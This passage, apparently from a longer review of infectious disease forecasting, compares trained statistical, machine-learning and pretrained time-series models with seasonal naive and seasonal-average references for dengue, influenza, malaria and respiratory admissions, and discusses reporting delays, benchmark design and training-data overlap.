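Researchers have compared models trained on one disease's past counts with seasonal references for dengue, influenza, malaria, diarrhoeal disease and respiratory hospital admissions. Most used an average of several years as the reference, as in the evaluation of Vietnam's dengue system. A study of two Auckland hospitals also tested last year's value alone. An average is usually harder to beat, so a model that beats a long average would probably beat the seasonal naive forecast by more.

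### Adding recent counts to the season

In *Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts*, Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2016) forecast monthly dengue cases one to six months ahead for Mexico and 17 of its states. They trained 39 models on data from 1985–1989, then refitted them at each monthly forecast origin from 1990 through 2007, which gave 216 forecasts for each horizon. They kept 2008–2012 for a final test. Their seasonal reference was the average for the same calendar month across all earlier years.

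Dengue in Mexico is strongly seasonal, but the size of the epidemic varies greatly from year to year. The country reported more than 50,000 cases in 1997 and fewer than 2,000 in 2000. The month-of-year average explained only about 24% of the variance in national cases. The table compares this average with national models that used progressively more information.

| What the models used | Result against the month-of-year average |
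|---|---|
| Temperature, rainfall or humidity from earlier months | None of the 12 models did better |
| Last month's count | Much better one month ahead, worse two months ahead |
| Last month's count and the same month a year earlier | Better at every horizon from one to six months |
| Both of these, plus weather | Better, but about the same as without weather |

Weather probably added so little because it also follows the calendar. A regression on the temperature four months earlier mostly reproduces the average seasonal curve, which the reference already contains. Weather looked more useful at first in individual states, where nine of the 17 models that did best at short horizons included a weather variable. But in the final test, a single model structure without weather was on average as accurate as these state-by-state choices one and two months ahead, and more than 4% more accurate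 three to six months ahead. The model chosen for Michoacán, which included temperature, did badly on the new data.

The structure with the best overall accuracy across all states and horizons needs only case counts, and it is simple enough to write out. Let z(t) be the logarithm of one plus the count in month t. The model builds a seasonal value from the same month in the past three years:

S(t) = (1 + a) z(t−12) + (b − a) z(t−24) − b z(t−36)

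It then adds part of the latest month's departure from its own seasonal value:

ẑ(t+h) = S(t+h) + φ^h [z(t) − S(t)]

The three weights in S add up to 1. If φ is 0.7 and last month had twice its usual number of cases, the forecast is 1.62 times the seasonal value one month ahead, 1.27 times at three months and 1.08 times at six. This is the same kind of rule as the one that adds part of the latest departure to the seasonal level, which had the lowest errors in the earlier calculation for weekly data.

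In every state, a and b were negative and b was closer to zero. Johansson and colleagues suggest that immunity explains this, because a large epidemic leaves fewer susceptible people for the next few seasons. Immunity may well contribute, since dengue has multi-year cycles. But independent noise around a fixed seasonal level would produce the same pattern, with a = −2/3 and b = −1/3, because an unusually high year is most likely to be followed by an ordinary one. With those values, S is the plain average of the three years. So the signs of the coefficients can't show whether the model has learned anything about immunity.

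Johansson and colleagues recommend a model of this kind as the standard baseline for dengue forecasts. It is a much stronger benchmark than the seasonal naive forecast, but it underestimated many epidemics in the final test, particularly in 2010. Its 95% prediction intervals for the peak season, made three months ahead, usually ran from almost no cases to more than Mexico had ever reported.

### How the gain shrinks as the horizon grows

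In Thailand, a dengue model beat the seasonal reference only for dates that had already passed when the forecasts were made. Reich, Lauer and colleagues (2016), in *Challenges in Real-Time Prediction of Infectious Disease*, forecast dengue haemorrhagic fever in each province in 2014, in two-week steps. Their reference was the median count for the same fortnight over the previous ten years. Their model multiplied each province's latest count by a growth factor that depended on the time of year, the long-term trend and recent growth in the three provinces with the most similar epidemics.

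Case reports took between one and 50 weeks to arrive, so the team discarded the latest six fortnights of data at every forecast date. The first six steps of each forecast therefore covered fortnights that had already passed, and only the seventh covered a future one. The table gives the model's MAE divided by that of the ten-year median.

| Step | Weeks from the forecast date | 25th percentile of provinces | Median province | 75th percentile |
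|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 10 before | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10 to 8 before | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 6 to 4 before | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 4 to 2 before | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.51 |
| 7 | 0 to 2 after | 0.90 | 1.32 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 6 to 8 after | 1.07 | 1.95 | 3.08 |

The paper's abstract reports that the model beat the seasonal reference in over half of provinces at a two-month horizon. The two months run from the last data the model used, so the target fortnight was already about a month in the past when the model made the forecast. For fortnights that had not yet happened, the ten-year median was more accurate than the model in most provinces.

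Late reports explain much of this. When Reich and colleagues reran the model on the complete data, with no reporting delays, its forecasts for the first fortnight after the forecast date improved in 74 of 76 provinces. The real-time error was typically 2.8 times the error with complete data. Dividing 1.32 by 2.8 suggests that without delays the model would have had roughly half the error of the ten-year median. Delays did not affect the median, because the counts it uses are at least a year old.

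The relative error also rises well above 1 at long horizons because nothing in the Thai model pulls a forecast back to the usual level for the season. It carries an unusual month forward in full, whereas the Mexican model lets the effect fade. In the earlier notation, a forecast that carries an unusual month forward in full has an error variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ^h) even if its seasonal curve is exactly right, against 1.1σ² for a ten-year average. Its error variance is larger than the average's once ρ^h falls below 0.45, which takes between seven and eight weeks if the weekly correlation is 0.9. In the median Thai province, the relative error reached 1 at about ten weeks.

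At very long horizons, the same formula gives a relative RMSE of only 1.35, so it doesn't fully explain the Thai figure of 1.95. Errors in the growth factor probably account for the rest, because they compound. A factor that is 10% too high in every fortnight makes the forecast 2.6 times too high after ten steps. Reich and colleagues saw explosive forecasts of this kind, mostly in the early and middle parts of the season. The test covers a single quiet year, with annual totals in the lower half of the historical record in 62 of 76 provinces, so other years could give different results.

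For influenza, the longest comparison against a seasonal average is *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (2019), in which Reich, Brooks and colleagues evaluated 22 models from five institutions. The models forecast the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness in the United States and its ten health regions over seven seasons, from 2010/11 to 2016/17. The reference was a historical seasonal average that did not change as new data arrived. Each model's score was the average probability it gave to values within half a percentage point of the one eventually observed.

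In forecasts for one week after the latest data, 15 of the 22 models beat the seasonal average in at least six of the seven seasons. In forecasts for four weeks after, only seven did. The model with the best four-week forecasts scored 0.55, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.31 at one to four weeks. As in Thailand, the "one week ahead" and "two weeks ahead" values were not really forecasts, because the latest data were two weeks old and those weeks had already happened or were just ending.

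Cramer and colleagues found the opposite trend in COVID-19 death forecasts, with more models beating the reference at four weeks than at one. The different references are enough to explain this. The COVID-19 hub used a last-value forecast, which gets worse quickly as the horizon grows, while a seasonal average is about equally accurate at every horizon. A study with only one reference can therefore make the same models look better at short horizons or at long ones, depending on the reference.

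Regions with regular seasons also leave less room for improvement. In New England, the seasonal average scored 0.37 and the models that beat it averaged 0.54. In Texas and four neighbouring states, the seasonal average scored 0.12 and the models that beat it averaged 0.24. These models were less accurate around Texas but improved more relative to the seasonal average, doubling its score there and raising it by just under half in New England.

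The influenza models had a larger relative advantage on the timing and height of the season. The best single model scored 0.36 on these targets, against 0.14 for the seasonal average. Over six or more seasons, 15 models did better than the average on the peak week, 12 on the peak height and eight on the start of the season. Absolute skill on such targets could still be low. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) found this for the timing of the season's start and peak in a challenge with 14 models. Some of the advantage over the seasonal average comes from forecasts made after the peak. Once cases have been falling for several weeks, a model that uses current data can be nearly certain when the peak was, while the fixed average still spreads its probability over many weeks. Before the peak, only one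 model gave the eventual height an average probability above 0.3.

Dengue forecasts also improve during the season. In *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics*, 16 teams forecast eight years of epidemics in Peru and Puerto Rico, and their forecasts were good late in the season but needed improvement early on. A hospital that sets its winter budget in October would want scores for the forecasts issued by then.

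Models that rely on recent counts are also less accurate when those counts are wrong. The average score of the four best influenza models that were not combinations of others fell by 0.29 when the first reported percentage was about three points below the final one. Revisions varied widely by region, with one region later changing more than half of its first reports by over half a percentage point and another changing fewer than 1% by that much. Differences in reporting systems may therefore explain some of the variation between places in how far a model beats the seasonal average.

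### Machine learning against simpler statistical models

The Mexican and Thai models are classical statistical models. Yaari, Galanti and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease forecasting to support public health*, tested whether machine learning does better, using weekly counts of malaria and diarrhoeal disease from the 11 provinces of Mozambique. They compared exponential smoothing with LightGBM, a tree-based method like XGBoost, and N-HiTS, a neural network designed for time series. The data began in January 2016 and the forecasts in July 2018. The team retrained every model each week until the end of 2022.

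Their seasonal reference was the average count for the same week in the previous two years. Of the several window lengths they tried, two years had the lowest error. The seasonal naive forecast uses a one-year window, so it was a weaker reference on these data. The three models beat the two-year average for both diseases at two, four and eight weeks, on every measure the team used for both. At 16 weeks they were better or about as good.

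The most accurate forecasts came from an ensemble that averaged the three models' forecasts, giving more weight to models with better recent scores. The table gives the ensemble's mean absolute percentage error, averaged over the provinces, and the ratio of that error to the error of the two-year average.

| Horizon | Malaria | Ratio | Diarrhoeal disease | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 16% | 0.42 | 13% | 0.45 |
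| 4 weeks | 19% | 0.50 | 15% | 0.52 |
| 8 weeks | 23% | 0.61 | 18% | 0.62 |
| 16 weeks | 28% | 0.74 | 21% | 0.72 |
| Two-year average | 38% | 1 | 29% | 1 |

Percentage errors can mislead when counts are near zero, but Mozambique records about 7.6 million malaria cases a year, and the other measures gave similar results. Errors varied widely between provinces. For malaria at 16 weeks, the ensemble's error was 14% in Zambezia and 45% in Maputo. Errors were larger in provinces whose counts varied more from week to week, and this variation explained 60–65% of the differences in error between provinces.

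The three single models were about equally accurate on average. Exponential smoothing tracks a current level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, so LightGBM and N-HiTS, which did no better, probably found little else in the counts. The models had only seven years of data, and Yaari and colleagues expect neural networks to gain more from longer records. N-HiTS also produced forecast ranges for malaria that were too narrow, which worsened its WIS. The two-year average had no ranges, so the study can't show whether the models' ranges beat a seasonal reference.

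Part of the gain in Mozambique may come from following a trend. Diarrhoeal disease declined in every province, and the data in a two-year average are 18 months old on average. If cases fall by 10% a year, the two-year average is 17% too high even without other errors. Exponential smoothing corrects for this within weeks. A last-value forecast would also have corrected for it and been a demanding test two weeks ahead, but the study did not include one.

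Albrecht, Broderick and colleagues (2024) compared more models on a smaller dataset in *Forecasting severe respiratory disease hospitalizations using machine learning algorithms*. They forecast admissions for severe respiratory infections at two Auckland hospitals that serve more than 900,000 people. The data cover 152 days a year, between May and October, from 2012 to 2019. The team replaced each day's count with the average of that day and the six before it, then forecast each of the next 21 days. They tested the forecasts on the winters of 2014 to 2019.

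This study used two seasonal references, the value on the same day of the previous year and the average for that day over all previous years. At horizons of seven days or more, most of the machine-learning models had lower percentage errors than both references in every winter except 2014, when the models had only two earlier winters to learn from. Two neural networks, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and DeepAR, were the most accurate overall. ARIMA and exponential smoothing did better when the training record was short, and the neural networks improved as it grew.

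The advantage over last year's value is good evidence that the current winter's admissions improve forecasts one week ahead. It is weaker evidence that machine learning does, because the study did not test a forecast that repeats the latest value. That forecast is harder to beat on seven-day averages than on raw daily counts.

The Auckland forecasts were much weaker at two and three weeks. In some winters their R² was negative, meaning a constant equal to that winter's average would have had a smaller squared error. Albrecht and colleagues judged these forecasts too inaccurate for practical use, although the models had lower errors than the seasonal references in most years. The one-week forecasts were usable but missed the mid-August peaks of 2014 and 2018.

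The hospitals tested patients for nine respiratory viruses, and the team expected a rise in infections with one virus to precede a rise in admissions. Adding the test results did not improve the forecasts consistently, because the relationship between each virus and total admissions changed from winter to winter. The search for the best settings took more than 70,000 processor-hours and made DeepAR much more accurate, but the Temporal Fusion Transformer did as well with its default settings at every horizon beyond one day.

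In the US influenza comparison, models built on transmission equations had no consistent advantage over statistical ones either. One week ahead, the three best statistical models averaged 0.49 and the three best transmission models averaged 0.43. At four weeks, the averages were 0.32 and 0.30. A seasonal ARIMA model, the same type as the Mexican dengue model, was among the six best of the 22. The transmission models may have had no consistent advantage because the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness depends on when people see a doctor and how clinics report, as well as on how the virus spreads.

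*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison of model types to ten seasons. In the six seasons from 2014/15 to 2019/20, when teams forecast influenza-like illness, statistical models generally beat both machine-learning and transmission models. In the four seasons from 2021/22 to 2024/25, when teams forecast hospital admissions, no type was consistently better. Machine learning may have caught up, but the target, the scoring and the set of teams also changed, and any of these could explain the difference. Teams that had taken part for more years also tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was significant in four seasons. Experience may improve forecasts, but teams with poor results may also be more likely to drop out.

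These results compare models with each other, and a model type can rank first without beating a simple reference by much. Among the hub's admissions forecasts, the last-value forecast beat most models in 2021–22 and six of 18 in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. Most neural networks in SpatialEpiBench also lost to the last-value forecast.

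### What combining several models adds

Averaging several forecasts helps when their errors partly cancel. If k forecasts have the same RMSE and each pair of errors has correlation r, the RMSE of their average is √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k) times that of a single forecast. Averaging three forecasts therefore lowers RMSE by 14% when r is 0.6, but by only 3% when r is 0.9. Models that learned the same seasonal curve from the same counts tend to make similar errors, so averaging them is unlikely to help much.

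In the invented epidemic from the earlier sections, the two-year average had an MAE of 38 for weeks 2 to 4, and the forecast that continued the growth rate had an MAE of 35. Averaging the two forecasts gives an MAE of 37, which is worse than the growth-rate forecast alone, because both forecasts were too low every week and their errors could not cancel.

*Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts* (Wu, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of ensembles for dengue. It covers forecasts of monthly cases one to three months ahead in over 180 places, including the provinces of Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, as well as Iquitos in Peru and San Juan in Puerto Rico. The 2024 preprint, *Ensemble Approaches for Robust and Generalizable Short-Term Forecasts of Dengue Fever*, lists 11 component models, including a last-value forecast, a seasonal baseline, autoregressive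 models, a transmission model and machine-learning methods. The ensembles either weighted all components equally or gave more weight to those with lower recent errors.

No model was best everywhere. Across the 187 places, the ensembles ranked in the top three more often than any component, and two versions had the lowest average percentage error. The closest individual model was a regularised vector autoregression, a linear model that forecasts several places together from their recent counts. In Malaysia, the equally weighted ensemble ranked only sixth. Wu and colleagues say the average improvement over the components may be modest.

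With 13 models of equal skill, each would reach the top three 23% of the time by chance, so frequent top-three places are good evidence that the ensembles are reliable. But rankings make it hard to see how far the models beat a simple forecast. A model could finish third in every province and still have nearly the same error as the seasonal baseline in tenth place. Someone deciding whether to replace last year's numbers with a model's forecast also needs the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's.

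Wu and colleagues also ran their ensembles in real time for 11 months in 2022 and 2023, when late and incomplete reports affected the inputs. They used four component models that could handle these gaps, and the ensembles again ranked in the top three, which is easier with four components than with 11. The trial is still valuable because few dengue ensembles have been tested on incomplete data, and the Thai results show how much late reports can worsen forecasts.

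In the influenza comparison, an ensemble of eight models from Carnegie Mellon University was best overall, with an average score of 0.37 against 0.20 for the seasonal average, but ten other models beat it in at least one season. Choosing a model on one season's results is therefore risky, and an ensemble reduces that risk even when it adds little accuracy. Hines and colleagues found that CDC's ensemble ranked among the top forecasts in all ten seasons.

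### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ most on how far ahead a model can beat the seasonal reference.

| Study | Seasonal reference | Models tested | Horizons with a lower error than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, dengue in Mexico | Average of all earlier years | Seasonal autoregressive | All, up to 6 months |
| Reich and colleagues, dengue in Thailand | Ten-year median | Growth-factor model | Up to about 10 weeks after the last data, in the median province |
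| Yaari and colleagues, malaria and diarrhoeal disease in Mozambique | Two-year average | Ensemble of three models | All, up to 16 weeks |
| Albrecht and colleagues, admissions in Auckland | Last year's value, and average of all earlier years | Most machine-learning models | 1 to 3 weeks, except in 2014 |

The choice of reference explains only part of the gap between Thailand and Mozambique. If counts vary independently around a fixed seasonal level, a two-year average has an RMSE about 17% higher than a ten-year average. A reference as strong as a ten-year average would raise the Mozambican malaria ratio at 16 weeks from 0.74 to about 0.86, so the model would still beat the reference. The Thai model would still do worse than a two-year average at 16 weeks, though its ratio would fall from 1.55 to about 1.33. These conversions are rough because the studies measure errors differently.

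The difference more likely comes from the models and the data. Unlike the Thai model, the Mozambican models include a seasonal level to which forecasts can return. The Mozambican test was also retrospective, while the Thai test used only the reports that had arrived by each forecast date and then discarded three months of them. A health department with slow reporting can expect its results to be closer to Thailand's.

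The studies also differ on whether the yearly pattern helps a model that already uses recent counts. In Mexico, adding a seasonal part to an autoregressive model improved it at every horizon. In Auckland, seasonal ARIMA was no better than ordinary ARIMA. The horizon probably explains the difference, because seasonal levels change little in three weeks but a great deal in six months. The Auckland data also cover only the winter, without the rise from summer or the fall back to it, and the timing and size of surges varied so much between winters that previous years were a poor guide to any particular week. The seasonal references do not explain the difference, because both comparisons are between two trained models.

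## Results for pretrained forecasting models

The models in the previous section were trained on past counts of the disease they forecast. A pretrained model can skip that training, which makes it attractive to a health department with short records or no modelling staff. Pretrained models did well in two recent tests on disease counts and less well in a third, but none of the three tests included a comparison with a seasonal naive forecast.

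### How such a model forecasts an unfamiliar disease

Amazon's Chronos-2, which appears in two of the tests, is a neural network with 120 million parameters that turns past counts into a forecast in four steps (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2026).

1. The user supplies the past counts in order, up to 8,192 of them. This history is the model's context.
2. The software subtracts the mean of the context, divides by its standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine. That function behaves like a logarithm for large values, so it shrinks epidemic peaks.
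3. The network cuts the series into blocks of 16 values and weighs the blocks against one another.
4. For each future week, the network outputs 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. The software then reverses the scaling to get cases.

In a classical autoregression, the weight on the count from a year ago is fixed after fitting. Chen and Wang explain that in this kind of network the weights depend on the history it receives. The same network can therefore rely on the latest weeks for one disease and on last year's season for another. Forecasting a series that the model was not trained on is called zero-shot forecasting.

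The output has some limits for surveillance work. A 95% range needs the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, which the software interpolates from neighbouring quantiles. The scaling formula can produce negative counts, which users should raise to zero. The quantiles describe each week separately, so they can't give a range for a four-week total or for the height of the peak.

The seasonal naive forecast is a useful test of a pretrained model because neither method is trained on the disease being forecast. The naive forecast uses one past count for each prediction, while the pretrained model can use the whole history. If the model does no better, its training on other data has added nothing of value for that disease.

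Comparing a pretrained model with the seasonal naive forecast is only fair if the model's context reaches back to last year's season. For a forecast h steps ahead, where h is at most the season length m, the context needs at least m − h + 1 values, or 49 for weekly data and a four-week horizon. A model that receives 24 weeks of counts in early December has data back to mid-June and none from the previous winter. A full year includes only one winter, which could have been a one-off wave, so two or three years are safer.

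Users can check whether a model uses the seasonal pattern in past counts by running it twice from the same forecast origins, once with 40 weeks of history and once with three years. If the errors are about equal, the older counts aren't helping. Ansari and colleagues recommend comparing Chronos-2 with statistical methods when the data are monthly and the history is short, as in many dengue records.

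### When the test data may be in the training data

A pretrained model may already have trained on the series used to test it, since many surveillance datasets are public. The seasonal naive forecast can't gain from this. Shchur and colleagues distinguish training on the earlier part of a test series from training on the test period itself. Training on the test period directly lowers the measured error. Training on the earlier part alone still means that the forecast is not zero-shot.

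Developers who submit a model to fev-bench must declare any overlap between its training data and the benchmark tasks. Among the models in the paper, Moirai-2.0 had overlap on 28 of the 100 tasks, TimesFM-2.5 on 10 and Chronos-2 on none. Shchur and colleagues replaced the score on each affected task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no overlap. When they instead dropped Moirai-2.0 and the 10 tasks on which any other model had overlap, the ranking stayed the same.

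The rule relies on honest reporting because outsiders cannot yet reliably detect overlap. It also does not cover copies of a dataset at another frequency, so a model trained on daily COVID-19 counts could be reported as having no overlap with weekly totals of the same counts. Similarly, a model trained on Belgium's data from last winter has indirect information about that winter in the Netherlands.

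Leakage probably explains little of Chronos-2's skill. The listed sources of its real training data include electricity meters, weather stations, road traffic and Wikipedia page visits, but no disease surveillance system. Ansari and colleagues also trained a version only on artificial series, which can't contain test data. On fev-bench, that version's skill against the seasonal naive forecast was 0.449 for ranges, compared with 0.469 for the matching version also trained on real data.

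The cleanest test uses seasons that began after the model's release, though this can mean waiting a year or more. If a model is already a few years old, an evaluator can compare its relative error before and after its release. A clear rise afterwards is a warning sign, but a weak one if there are only one or two seasons on each side.

### Tests that include the seasonal naive forecast

In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025), the seasonal naive forecast beat every pretrained model on every cloud computing dataset and at every horizon, typically with half the error of Google's TimesFM. Newer models have since beaten the seasonal naive forecast on general leaderboards, but the result shows that a broadly trained model can do much worse than this benchmark on an unfamiliar kind of data.

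Seven of the 100 tasks in fev-bench concern an infectious disease. One covers influenza-like illness in Europe and six cover COVID-19 in the United Kingdom. Three of the COVID-19 tasks include cumulative totals, which normally do not fall. The seasonal naive forecast repeats an earlier total, so it will be too low while cases continue, and beating it on these totals is little evidence of a model's skill.

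The influenza task is more useful. It has 25 series with a median length of 201 weeks, a 13-week horizon and 10 forecast origins. Shchur and colleagues report only averages over many tasks in the paper, but they publish the results for each task online. The seasonal period, m, in the task definition is worth checking, because if m is 1, the reference is the last-value forecast, not last winter's counts.

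### Forty epidemic datasets

The largest test on disease data, *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, May 2026), compared 15 models on 40 datasets. Of these datasets, 21 cover COVID-19, nine cover dengue, and the rest cover influenza, measles, chickenpox, tuberculosis, Zika and chikungunya. Forecast horizons ran up to 30 days for daily data, 12 weeks for weekly data and 24 months for monthly data.

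The two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, had the lowest median errors at every horizon, and the naive forecast had the highest. At the shortest horizon, Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.04 out of 15, and TimesFM had 2.43. The best model trained on the datasets, a neural network called KAN, averaged 5.66, and XGBoost averaged 6.28.

The table shows six datasets at the shortest horizon, which is seven days, four weeks or six months depending on the dataset. The scores are mean absolute scaled errors (MASE), which divide the forecast error by the average change from one time step to the next. The third column gives the lowest score among the 12 trained models, though a forecaster could not have known in advance which model that would be.

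| Dataset | Naive | Best trained model | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, United States, weekly | 2.71 | 1.63 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Measles, United States, weekly | 12.31 | 10.31 | 5.62 | 6.13 |
| Dengue, Colombia, weekly | 4.79 | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Chickenpox, Hungary, weekly | 1.30 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Dengue, Brazil, monthly | 1.48 | 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| COVID-19, Czech Republic, daily | 2.463 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

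Both pretrained models beat the naive forecast at this horizon on 38 of the 40 datasets, all except COVID-19 in Chile and dengue in Brazil. The Brazilian series has 20 years of monthly counts, so it is one of the datasets where an average of past years would be easy to compute.

Panja and colleagues describe their naive forecast as a random walk, which repeats the last observed value. None of the 15 models is a seasonal naive forecast or a seasonal average. Repeating the previous year's values would make little sense for the 19 daily COVID-19 datasets, although repeating the previous week's values would be reasonable. But 12 of the other datasets cover about five years or more of a disease other than COVID-19, so a yearly seasonal benchmark was possible for them.

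The study also gave each model an input window of 24 observations, which covers two years of monthly data but less than half a year of weekly data. At the weekly horizons of 4, 8 and 12 weeks, a model needs at least 41 observations to include the value from a year before the forecast week. If the window applied to the pretrained models too, they won on weekly data without any information about the previous season. They might have done better with the full history. A seasonal naive forecast would have used the value from a year earlier, which no model received, so the results don't show whether it would have beaten them.

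It is also unclear how much of a season each test covered, because Panja and colleagues describe the evaluation as "fixed-origin" in one place and as a rolling window in another. Both influenza datasets end on 20 September 2020. If each forecast started from a single origin near the end of the series, the influenza tests contain no winter. Even the 12-week forecasts would cover only late June to September, during a pandemic.

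The naive forecast's scores are also hard to reconcile with its description. Suppose a region averaged 500 COVID-19 cases a day over four years, with a typical change of 200 from one day to the next, but recorded about two cases a day at the end. A last-value forecast would miss by about one case, giving a MASE of 0.005, while a forecast of the four-year mean would miss by 498, giving a MASE of 2.5.

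The Czech series, which runs from March 2020 to May 2024, follows this pattern. Most models scored below 0.1 on it, while the naive forecast scored 2.463. The naive forecast scored similarly on the Belgian and Italian COVID-19 data. The benchmark may therefore have used a naive forecast closer to the historical mean. The choice of naive forecast affects the pretrained models' lead over it, but not their lead over the trained models.

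### Respiratory illness in Europe

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 against the ensemble of RespiCast, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's forecast hub for respiratory diseases. The test covered acute respiratory infection and influenza-like illness in 31 countries, with 67 forecast origins from October 2024 to January 2026. Chronos-2 received the data as they stood on each forecast date.

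The scores compare each model's weighted interval score (WIS) with that of a simple quantile baseline from the hub. A score of 0 means the model's WIS equals the baseline's, and 1 means it is half the baseline's. Chronos-2 was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infection. Forecasting all countries together improved its forecasts further, perhaps because a rise in one country can precede a rise in its neighbours.

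This is a demanding comparison because combinations of models have been among the most reliable forecasters in other hubs. The data handling is also more careful than in many tests. The p-value below 0.001 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 67 origins cover only one full winter and part of a second, and errors in neighbouring weeks are correlated. The hub's teams also had to submit their forecasts before the outcome was known, while Amazon's researchers ran Chronos-2 on stored data.

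The comparison does not include a seasonal naive forecast, though the European influenza series in fev-bench suggest that many countries have several years of data. This omission matters most at the longer horizons, where seasonal references are strongest and Chronos-2 did best. Chronos-2 may have beaten the ensemble by following the season more closely, but a seasonal naive forecast also follows the season because it repeats last winter's counts.

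### Influenza-like illness in the United States

In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (June 2026), Jafari, Fox and colleagues reported a less favourable result for models without any training on the disease. They used about 20 years of weekly influenza-like illness data from the ten US health regions, forecast one to four weeks ahead, and held back the later years for the test. The table gives mean squared errors for six of the models.

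| Model | What it learned from | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Influenza-like illness | 0.145 | 0.558 | 1.163 | 1.981 |
| Chronos-T5-base | Other data only | 0.151 | 0.483 | 0.850 | 1.247 |
| PatchTST | Influenza-like illness | 0.129 | 0.355 | 0.548 | 0.722 |
| PatchTST | M4 competition data, then influenza-like illness | 0.130 | 0.337 | 0.517 | 0.677 |
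| PatchTST | Influenza hospitalisations, then influenza-like illness | 0.124 | 0.331 | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| MultiFoundationCore | Combines several pretrained models | 0.118 | 0.306 | 0.475 | 0.627 |

Chronos-T5-base, an earlier relative of Chronos-2, had an average error 29% below ARIMA's. But its error was 56% above that of PatchTST, a neural network trained only on influenza-like illness. PatchTST was also more accurate one week ahead in regions outside its training data, with an error of 0.166 against 0.213 for the best Chronos model. A department with little data of its own might therefore do better with a model trained on the same disease elsewhere. The study did not include Chronos-2, which is clearly more accurate than the older Chronos-Bolt on fev-bench.

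Pretraining modestly reduced PatchTST's average error, from 0.439 without pretraining to 0.412 when the model was pretrained on hospitalisations, 0.415 on M4, 0.419 on COVID-19 deaths and 0.422 on road traffic. Jafari and colleagues attribute the best result to the close link between hospitalisations and influenza-like illness. But pretraining on road traffic produced more than half of the same gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from training on time series in general.

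The hospitalisation data cover roughly the last three influenza seasons and the illness data run into early 2025, so they may include the same winters in the same regions. If the pretraining data did not stop before the test weeks, the model could have learned the shape of the epidemics it later forecast. But pretraining on the M4 and traffic data, which contain no influenza seasons, lowered the error almost as much, so such leakage could explain only a small part of the gain.

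The main comparison has no seasonal naive or last-value forecast. It does include the normalised Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NNSE), which compares each model with a forecast of the mean. A model's squared error as a share of the mean forecast's is 1/NNSE − 1. Four weeks ahead, this share is 0.52 for Chronos-T5-base, 0.30 for PatchTST and 0.26 for MultiFoundationCore.

The seasonal naive forecast can be placed roughly on the same scale. If a fixed seasonal curve explains a share s of the variance and the rest is independent noise, its squared error is 2(1 − s) times that of forecasting the mean. It would match Chronos-T5-base if s were 0.74 and PatchTST if s were 0.85. Influenza-like illness was fairly regular before 2020, but the pandemic disrupted several seasons, so the comparison depends heavily on the test years.

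### Models pretrained on epidemics

Road traffic and electricity use don't spread from person to person, so a model might learn more from epidemics. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes*, trained a model called CAPE on millions of simulated epidemics along with historical disease data. Their simulator chooses from 12 population groups, such as susceptible and infectious people, and links them with randomly chosen rules. It can also make the transmission rate β vary with the season:

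β(t) = β₀ [1 + ε cos(2πt/T + φ)]

Here β₀ is the average rate, ε is the strength of the seasonal effect, T is its period and φ sets its timing. A model trained on many such curves should allow for epidemics that return each year at different sizes. However, the simulated seasonal effect is perfectly regular, while holidays, weather and new variants disturb real seasons.

Without training on the target series, CAPE had lower squared and absolute errors than the competing models across 17 diseases in the United States. Because CAPE's training also included real disease data, readers should check that those data end before the test period. Liu and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues, and Ansari and colleagues each tested a model of their own. Developers usually know their own model best and may set it up more skilfully than competing ones.

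### Why a naive forecast is easy to beat in one benchmark and hard in another

Most models in SpatialEpiBench did worse than the last-value forecast, while in EpiCastBench the naive forecast had the highest median error. Part of the difference is that SpatialEpiBench mainly tested neural networks trained from scratch on each dataset, which did poorly in both benchmarks. At the shortest horizon in EpiCastBench, the naive forecast had an average rank of 10.29 (lower is better), compared with 9.35 for LSTM, 10.13 for TCN, 10.22 for the Transformer and 11.83 for N-BEATS. Only the pretrained models, KAN and the tree ensembles clearly beat the naive forecast.

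The forecast horizons also differ. SpatialEpiBench stopped at four weeks, when the latest count is still a good predictor. EpiCastBench extended to 12 weeks for weekly data and two years for monthly data, long enough for an epidemic to rise and disappear. The longer horizons can't explain the result at seven days, though, where a last-value forecast should be strong.

The seven-day averages in SpatialEpiBench also favoured the last-value forecast, whereas unsmoothed daily counts put it at a disadvantage. If an agency reports few cases on Sundays and the last observed day is a Sunday, the last-value forecast repeats that low count for the whole month. With a single forecast origin, one such count can determine the result.

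The doubtful scores of EpiCastBench's naive forecast may matter more than any of these differences. If that forecast was really the historical mean, it would have large errors whenever a long COVID-19 series ended in a quiet period, and a model could beat it just by forecasting low counts like the recent ones.

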